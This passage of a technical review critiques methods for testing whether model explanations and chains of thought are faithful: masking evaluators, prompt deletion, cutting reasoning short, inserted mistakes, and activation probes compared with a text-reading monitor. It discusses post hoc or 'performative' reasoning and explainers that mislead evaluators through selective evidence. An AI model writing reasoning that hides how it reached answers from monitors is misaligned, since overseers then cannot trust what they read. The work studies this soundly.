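Jethani and colleagues correct for this with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being removed, whatever the image shows. The evaluator therefore can't learn a code from the mask and must use the pixel values. In the example with black corners, its accuracy would be 50%. Given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each MNIST image, it identified 11.4% of the digits, close to chance for ten classes.

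They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way. REAL-X reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared explanations from four methods for 50 chest X-rays and nearly always ranked REAL-X's first.

The mask can also reveal part of the answer to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which the sign of one input determines which of the others affect the label. A correct explanation always includes that input. L2X included it in only 24 to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, because its predictor could infer the sign from which other inputs were present. REAL-X included it in every case.

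EVAL-X trains its evaluator on images with about half of their pixels visible, and almost never on images with just one, so the evaluator's score for a one-pixel explanation depends on how well it generalizes. Hase and colleagues add that the evaluator is a separate model, so its results may not describe the model being explained.

Random masks also don't prevent an explainer from choosing evidence selectively. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) give the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but an explanation that leaves out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. They proved that an explainer with access to the correct label can make the label easier to predict from the chosen words than from the whole text. An explainer with only the model's prediction can't do this on average,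 but it can still make the prediction look too certain in individual cases.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness. Its method picks words by how strongly they are associated with the model's predicted label, and uses no other information about the model. On film reviews, EVAL-X didn't flag these explanations at any length from 10 to 100 tokens. The chosen words do indicate the label, so an evaluator that reads them won't flag them even if the model used different words.

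Puli et al. (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, proved that neither remove-and-retrain nor EVAL-X is guaranteed to rank explanations without such codes above those with them. They proposed another score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them in this order.

### Deleting parts of a prompt

With large language models, retraining for every deletion is impractical, so recent studies run the same model on a shortened prompt. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) gives a typical measure. Let L be the average log-probability per token of the model's original response. The influence of the k-th word of the prompt is

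Δ_k = |L without word k − L with the full prompt|

Because the measure uses the absolute value, a word counts as influential whether removing it makes the response more or less likely. The measure can understate influence because the model also sees the earlier part of its original response when it scores each token. For example, if the first sentence of the response repeats a number from the prompt, later sentences may stay just as likely without the number in the prompt.

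Measuring each token's effect by deleting it takes one run per token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show how to estimate all these effects in a number of runs that depends on the acceptable error, not on the prompt's length. The method works if the model meets a stability condition, for which they found evidence. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains models to predict what a deletion would do, such as whether removing the hint "B" would change an answer, and what the new answer would be.

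*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divides each prompt into three components, deletes one at a time, and counts how often the answer changes in five samples. In one problem, Kalinda places 4 puzzle pieces per minute, her mother places half as many, and the model must say how many hours they need to finish a 360-piece puzzle. The correct answer is 1. Without the request to convert to hours, the model usually answered 60, the number of minutes. Without the puzzle's size and the rates, it guessed small numbers of hours.

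A guess of 1 would count as no change, even though the model had nothing left to calculate with. The score could then rank the request for hours above the numbers. This is the reverse of the strange-input problem, because here an uninformed guess can hide the effect of a deletion.

It is also hard to tell from deletion whether a model took an answer from its input or from what it learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. Deleting a passage may not change the answer, even if the model took the answer from it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training or another passage may repeat it.

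Abbas and colleagues therefore tested directly whether models relied on the passages. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false date, and from memory if it gave the original. By this test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

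Deleting one passage at a time predicted these results poorly. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, the size of the drop in likelihood told them apart correctly 54 to 67% of the time across six models, where guessing would get 50%. The best of ten methods averaged 79%. It compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with all the passages present and with none. Abbas and colleagues caution that even this method measures what information the model had in memory rather than what it used to answer.

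Substitution can create strange inputs as well. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In an earlier version of the test, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, and the contradiction roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false date and the one from memory, and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong.

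## Cutting a chain of thought short

Deleting part of a chain of thought tests whether a model uses the reasoning it wrote, much as deleting words from a prompt tests whether it uses the prompt. A model may work out its answer in the text, or it may settle on an answer before writing and then produce reasoning to fit. To find out which, researchers cut the reasoning off partway, ask for an answer immediately, and compare it with the answer the model gave after the full text. The predictor is the target model itself, and the restricted view is the question plus part of the reasoning.

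### Four ways to alter the reasoning

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a language model with 175 billion parameters eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences. After each chain they asked for the single most likely answer. They then altered the reasoning in four ways and asked again:

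1. **Early answering.** They kept none of the sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer already matches the final one, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
2. **Adding mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error. They deleted everything after it and had the original model continue from there.
3. **Paraphrasing.** A language model that couldn't see the question reworded the opening sentences, and the original model wrote the rest. If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should fall.
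4. **Filler.** They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. If this improves accuracy, then part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text says.

In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. Its original reasoning gave the correct answer, 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

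Filler didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight tests, and paraphrasing left it almost unchanged. For this model, the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from the content of the text.

### The area over the curve

Early answering produces a curve, with the share of the reasoning provided on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that match the final one on the vertical axis. Lanham and colleagues summarize it by the area over the curve, which is 1 minus the curve's average height. A score of 0 means the answer never changes, and a higher score means the answer depends more on the reasoning.

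For example, suppose a set of four-sentence chains gives these results:

| Sentences provided | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the final one | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives four segments with average heights of 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 70%, so the area over the curve is 0.30. A test's overall score is the average of this area across chain lengths, weighted by how common each length is.

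The eight tests gave very different scores:

| Test | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
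| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but less than 10% on each of the last three tests. The scores had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

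The scores for mistakes are higher on every test. A mistake can lead the model to a particular wrong answer, which a cut doesn't do. The model also regenerates the rest of the reasoning with some randomness, so a few answers would probably change even without a mistake.

Low scores on easy tests are partly due to the model's high accuracy without reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers had to agree on at least about 92% of questions. This means the curve has to start near the top, however much the model uses the reasoning.

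### Larger models and a disputed correction

Lanham and colleagues also compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they measured only how often removing all of the reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight tests, the largest model's answer changed less often than that of a model with 13 billion parameters. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a less capable model may be a better choice when faithful reasoning matters.

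*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found a similar pattern in two of them. In the Pythia family, the turning point was at about 1 billion parameters rather than 13 billion.

They also noticed that weak models often favour one letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks as if it ignores its reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the choices, counted how often the model picked the same letter again without reasoning, and divided by that rate:

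normalized score = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

The normalized score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), while the original score barely did (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all.

However, the formula itself creates some of that correlation. On a four-choice test, a model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without reasoning, scores 1/0.25 = 4, because shuffling moves the correct answer to a different letter three times out of four. The objection about favourite letters is sound, but this correction makes the score depend on accuracy, because the denominator does.

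Results for newer models are less reliable. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, compared answers with and without reasoning on 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Reasoning changed 54% of GPT-5.2's answers, 44% of DeepSeek-v3.2's, 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 26% of Gemini 3 Flash's. But Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. A measurement fault is a more likely explanation than Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains. The model writes each chain without seeing the others, and the test scores each one separately, so the number of chains shouldn't affect the average.

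### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain, and they take it as a sign of this when cutting the reasoning short leaves the answer unchanged. They also say that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. This could happen in at least two ways.

First, the model may read the answer from its written reasoning when the text is there, but work out the same answer internally when the text is missing. The same problem arose earlier for an input that has an exact copy.

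Second, the text may accurately report a calculation that the model also carries out internally. A large model might multiply 0.3 by 0.24 without writing anything down and then write out the same multiplication. Cutting the text wouldn't change the answer, but the text would still describe how the model got it. Bentham and colleagues similarly propose that larger models may hold the content of the reasoning in their parameters.

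A changed answer is also ambiguous, because reasoning that stops midway is an unusual input and the interruption itself may cause some of the errors.

*Drop the Act* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by separating three questions. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, logical faithfulness whether the written premises imply the answer, and causal faithfulness whether the visible steps caused the internal computation. Forced answering measures only the temporal kind. The paper defines the commitment point c as the first step after which a forced answer is correct, and calls every later step performative. For a chain of T steps, the performative share is

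(T − c) / (T − 1)

If a model writes ten steps and first gives the correct answer when stopped after the fourth, the share is 6/9, or 67%. On a multiple-choice question, a lucky guess at an early step would inflate this figure. "Performative" is also a strong word for steps that may check the answer, which is useful even when the answer is right.

### Mistakes on easy and hard questions

Inserting a mistake in a chain of thought has an advantage over cutting it short, because the text and the model's own calculation then lead to different answers. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises did the same for sentence pairs. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that the open model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted the rest and had the model continue.

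The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it followed the mistakes more often where it was less accurate.

The mistakes were wrong numbers or operations on GSM8K and false statements on the other tests, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. When Jia and Mu inserted false statements into GSM8K reasoning, the error rate was still only 6.5%, compared with 64.5% when they inserted wrong numbers into the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard. The difficulty of the problems therefore matters even when the type of mistake is the same.

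The size of the effect is less certain. Two people labelled a random sample and found that the model had followed the mistake in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The rate for the same BIG-Bench Hard cases was 44% under the automatic labels, partly because they marked some correct answers as wrong. The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where every question has the same format. The rate there ranged across subjects from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

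Jia and Mu describe the reasoning on easy tasks as decorative, meaning it has little effect on the answer. But a model that reads "15 × 2 = 32" and carries on with 30 may have read the text closely and corrected it. A version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, followed only 2.7 to 16.8% of the mistakes, which Jia and Mu attribute to its tendency to check its own work. A model that checks its reasoning can therefore get the same result on this test as one that doesn't use it. Jia and Mu acknowledge that ignoring a mistake is compatible with faithful reasoning, since their test shows only whether the text constrains the answer.

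### Damaging or removing a single step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. They corrupted one step, cut everything after it, and looked at the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. The margin is the highest logit of a correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, divided by a typical spread of logits for that model. Their score is the percentage of the margin that the damage removes:

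score = 100 × (margin with intact reasoning − margin with damaged reasoning) / |margin with intact reasoning|

A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives a score of 75, and one that rises gives a negative score.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, the average scores were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, which asks for chains of deductions about invented creatures, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Llama 20.6. Gemma scored −52.5 while answering 99% correctly, so damaging the text made it more confident in the right answer. They infer that Gemma had worked out the answer without the text and that the text interfered.

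They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step where damage has the greatest average effect. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and suggest that models could skip the steps after it. But their results range more widely, from step 5 of 8 on GSM8K to the last of 16 steps on PrOntoQA, where there are no later steps to skip.

The peak may also occur simply because a late step in an arithmetic problem often contains the answer, so corrupting it puts a wrong answer directly before the model has to respond. Corrupting a still later step may have little effect because the intact earlier steps already contain the answer. Ye and colleagues accept that their design can't distinguish a step the model doesn't use from one that earlier steps have made unnecessary.

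In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the chain of thought and kept the others. They define necessity as the percentage of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the percentage that lead to the same answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. They tested 16 models, including those below, on film-review sentiment and GSM8K.

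| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning. Both o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 received this training.

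The low necessity figures are believable, but they don't show that the model doesn't use its reasoning. The model still has the review, and GPT-5.4 needs little help to recognize "very, very slow" as a complaint. High sufficiency may likewise mean only that the model can answer from the review.

Redundant steps could explain why removing one changes GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time, though Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, removing a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so 0.1% would require an absurd 1,000 routes. But two routes are enough if each is sufficient by itself, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact, and necessity is then zero.

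The high figures are harder to believe. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed blindly would match its earlier answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini matched its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time. Blank or misread replies counted as changed answers would explain this better than genuine reasoning does. Kimi-K2.5 was right on only 3% of reviews when asked to answer directly, which is also far below chance.

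Basu and Chakraborty found one such fault in the program that reads answers on a news-classification task. After they corrected it, Claude's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% and its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%. Until they rule out similar faults elsewhere, the comparison between training methods is weak evidence.

### How important a step looks and how important it is

Many developers ask language models to judge which steps in a chain of thought matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text contains enough information to tell. They measured each step's importance by resampling:

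1. Stop the reasoning just before the step, let the model finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer.
2. Do the same from just after the step.
3. Take the difference between the two rates as the step's importance.

They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, a step suggesting that there might be an error in the problem setup had no effect. A later step with similar wording suggested an error in the coordinates of point A. It uncovered a real mistake and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

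Du and colleagues ran this on solutions to 180 maths problems by small Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, with its extended thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They asked four language models to rate each step from its text. They also fine-tuned a version of each of the four, called a critic, on the measured values. Estimates from 50 samples are noisy, so even a perfect judge couldn't match every label. The researchers estimated the best achievable result by using half of the samples to predict the labels computed from the other half.

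The table shows how many of the steps that the better critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The steps come from held-out solutions in the same datasets.

| Solutions | Critics' precision | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Ending in the correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The models without fine-tuning did much worse. The best of them scored about a ninth of what was achievable on a measure that covers the whole ranking.

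The critics may have succeeded with wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those solutions is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find. In correct solutions, they mostly failed to find the steps that made the difference. Du and colleagues suggest that the text may carry little usable information about which steps matter. How much information is usable depends on the predictor, but using a much larger critic hardly helped. The critics were all language models, so the result doesn't directly measure how well people would do.

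A step can also be necessary and still have zero importance in this sense. Suppose a model can evaluate a logical expression only by writing out the steps, and reliably works out each part wherever it resumes. Every step then has zero importance, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Removing a step and forcing an answer could instead show that the step is important.

Du and colleagues also measured the share of solutions in which the model was likely to reach the correct answer from every point, including the start. This share rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its thinking mode, which they take to mean that it had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 completions includes fresh reasoning, so a high success rate at the start may mean either that the model already has the answer or that it can reliably work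 it out in the text. Forcing an answer before the first step would help to separate these possibilities, as would looking for the answer in the model's activations at that point.

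## Reading the answer from activations before the text states it

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning to ask for an answer may change the answer. A probe avoids this problem because it predicts the final answer from the model's activations without interrupting the reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared a probe with two other predictors and concluded that a reasoning model's answer is often settled long before it appears in the text. The probe does predict the answer early, but it is harder to show that the answer was already settled at that point.

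### Three predictors with the same unfinished reasoning

The main target models were two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They answered four-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, three predictors tried to name the letter that the model would finally choose:

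- **A probe** used the model's activations up to that point.
- **Forced answering** made the model itself answer immediately.
- **A monitor**, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far.

An ordinary linear probe uses the activation at a single token. Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to draw on. In its simplest form, with h_i for the activation at token i, and q and W learned in training, it works like this:

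a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

prediction = softmax(W Σ_i a_i h_i)

The weights a_i add up to 1, so the probe classifies a weighted average of all the activations so far. The researchers trained one probe per layer on reasoning cut off at random points and reported the best layer.

On held-out MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 matched the model's final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. A single-token linear probe matched it 31.9% of the time, and chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues think the model doesn't keep its answer at every token. If so, a probe applied to an arbitrary token would usually miss the answer, while an attention probe can put most of its weight on the few tokens that carry it.

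Single-token probes work when researchers choose the right token. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning begins, using five smaller models and four yes-or-no tasks. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging statements about sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task where reasoning generally helped most.

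The linear probe's 31.9% may also be too low. Boppana and colleagues trained it with the settings they had chosen for the attention probe, and these settings strongly affect the results. With a lower learning rate, the attention probe reached only about 25.5%.

### The gap between probe and monitor

To compare the predictors, Boppana and colleagues calculated what they call a performativity rate.

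| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These rates are differences in slope, not in accuracy. The researchers fitted a curve to each predictor's accuracy as the reasoning progressed and averaged the difference between the slopes. If position runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, a rate of 0.417 means the monitor's accuracy rose about 42 percentage points more than the probe's. The probe had less room to improve because its accuracy was high from the beginning.

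The rate is zero when the two curves rise in parallel, however far apart they are. The rate of 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that further reasoning helped the monitor and the probe about equally, although the probe stayed more accurate. Boppana and colleagues call this genuine reasoning and the MMLU pattern performative. Goodfire, the company where most of them work, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception.

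The contrast between the two tests is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, which could have made them less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and gives the same pattern.

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers attribute this pattern to the same questions being harder for smaller models, which have to work out more in the text. Part of the difference may come from the probes, since many of those for the 14-billion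 model failed completely, possibly because their training was unstable.

For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, even though the model had more of its own work to draw on. The probes' accuracy didn't drop in this way, which suggests that interrupting the model distorted its answers.

The probe's confidence was close to its actual accuracy, so it can also help decide when to stop the model's reasoning. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. The savings on GPQA-Diamond depend on the threshold. The paper reports 50% with 97% of the accuracy kept, while Goodfire's summary reports 33% with no loss. For GPT-OSS, the summary gives savings of 61% on MMLU and 26% on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping early in this way only requires the probe to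 predict the answer well, whether or not the model "knew" it.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for moments when the text changes course, such as backtracking or a sudden realization. If the model wrote these only for show, they should be just as common when the probe is confident. The probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses. Those responses had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a twofold difference doesn't support so strong a claim. Individual changes of course also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in its prediction.

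### A monitor with instructions to abstain

The comparison between probe and monitor is uneven because the probe always had to choose a letter. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to answer "N/A" unless the text showed a clear leaning. An abstention can't earn more credit than a guess, so the monitor was bound to do badly early on, when models are usually still considering the options.

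The monitor therefore measures whether the text has stated a preference. That is the right comparison for the claim that the text doesn't reveal how confident the model is, but it can't show that the activations contain information missing from the text. The model computes its activations from the text it has read, so they can make that information easier to use but can't add to it.

### What the question gives away

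The probe's view includes the activations from the question. Some of the probes for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer well above chance while the model was still processing the prompt, before any reasoning. The model may already have selected its answer. Or its activations may just have made the correct answer easy to work out, which would be enough to predict the final answer because the model is usually right. A baseline with only the question would show how much the reasoning adds to the prediction.

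David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. David interprets this as evidence that the model assesses its chances of success early.

Four tokens can hardly contain any mathematics, so the probe must have got most of its information from the question. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Someone who knew only which half a problem came from could predict success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one, and would be right

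(85.1% + 67.9%) / 2 = 76.5%

of the time, as often as the probe. The AUC of this rule would be 0.77. Within the easy and hard halves, the probe's AUCs were 0.77 and 0.72, so it detected something beyond the split, but each half still combined two levels of difficulty. David's own baselines, the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token, don't measure difficulty directly.

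The labels may also be flawed. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. The success rates imply about 621 failures, so most failures may be solutions that were cut off. In that case, the probe would mainly be predicting which problems need a long solution.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether six models would answer a question correctly, using each model's activations at the question's last token. For comparison, they trained text-only classifiers on a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. On trivia questions like those in the training data, a text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe. On questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums, the probe beat the best baseline by 4 to 39 AUC points. None of the methods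 predicted correctness well on the maths problems of GSM8K.

So a probe can succeed on familiar questions without detecting anything specific to the model. The probe transferred to new topics better than the text-only classifiers did, which is some evidence that the activations reflect what the model itself can answer. But the probe also used a simpler statistical method, which might have transferred better with any input.

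Questions that the target model gets wrong provide a stronger test. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. On the 102 test questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself would predict the correct answer more often. The probe also wasn't just detecting an answer already stated in the text. Its accuracy was 73.1% before the text first mentioned the chosen letter and 90.0% afterwards, on questions where the two could be compared. This is good evidence that activations can reveal which answer a model is likely to give before the text states it.

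### The final answer or the next word

A probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the reasoning often mentions wrong candidates before the right one. They took the activation just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the text hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same type to predict the final answer.

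| Model | Next candidate | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes could predict the next candidate but revealed almost nothing about the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, their accuracy on the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the conclusion first mentioned it, and reached 85.7% one token before. Someone who tested only that last position might mistake the word the model was about to write for a decision it had already made.

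On the MMLU questions, the order was reversed. The probe for Qwen3-8B's final answer scored 62.8 percentage points above its baseline, while the probe for the next letter scored only 23.0 points above its own. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes failed to train, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

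They also tried to reproduce the early predictions in *Reasoning Theater* with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for always guessing the most common answer letter. The probe used only the last 64 tokens, so it would miss the early information if that information is stored at the question's tokens, as the results for the full DeepSeek-R1 suggest.

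### Control tasks and conditional probing

A probe can also succeed by learning the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

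| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can memorize nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

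*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which would fail on some real sentences.

Boppana and colleagues used a similar-looking control, training an attention probe on random answers. It predicted the model's real answers only 28.2% of the time, and they inferred that their ordinary probes read out existing information without doing extra computation. The control can't support that inference because the MMLU test questions are new, so a probe trained on random answers will score at chance on them however much computation it can do. In Hewitt and Liang's control, the same words appear again in the test data, so a probe can score well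 by memorizing their tags.

A useful control for reasoning has to target something that recurs, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the chain of thought. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from the chain will lead to the correct answer, which happens more often with activations from early in the chain. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they weren't relying on position alone.

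Conditional probing measures what a view adds to a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa and ELMo. Ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in RoBERTa's later layers. When they also gave the probe the plain word vectors, the information that a layer added to those vectors lasted much deeper into the network, so the information that faded was what the word itself supplied.

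The same method would suit *Reasoning Theater*. One probe would receive the activations from the question, and another would receive those plus the activations from the reasoning. The difference in how well they predict the answer would measure what the reasoning adds. On easy questions, this difference should be small if the model has the answer from the start. The comparison wouldn't show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds.

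### Deleting what a probe finds

To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deleting a property from BERT's activations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common value.
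4. Give the altered activations back to BERT and measure how well it predicts words.

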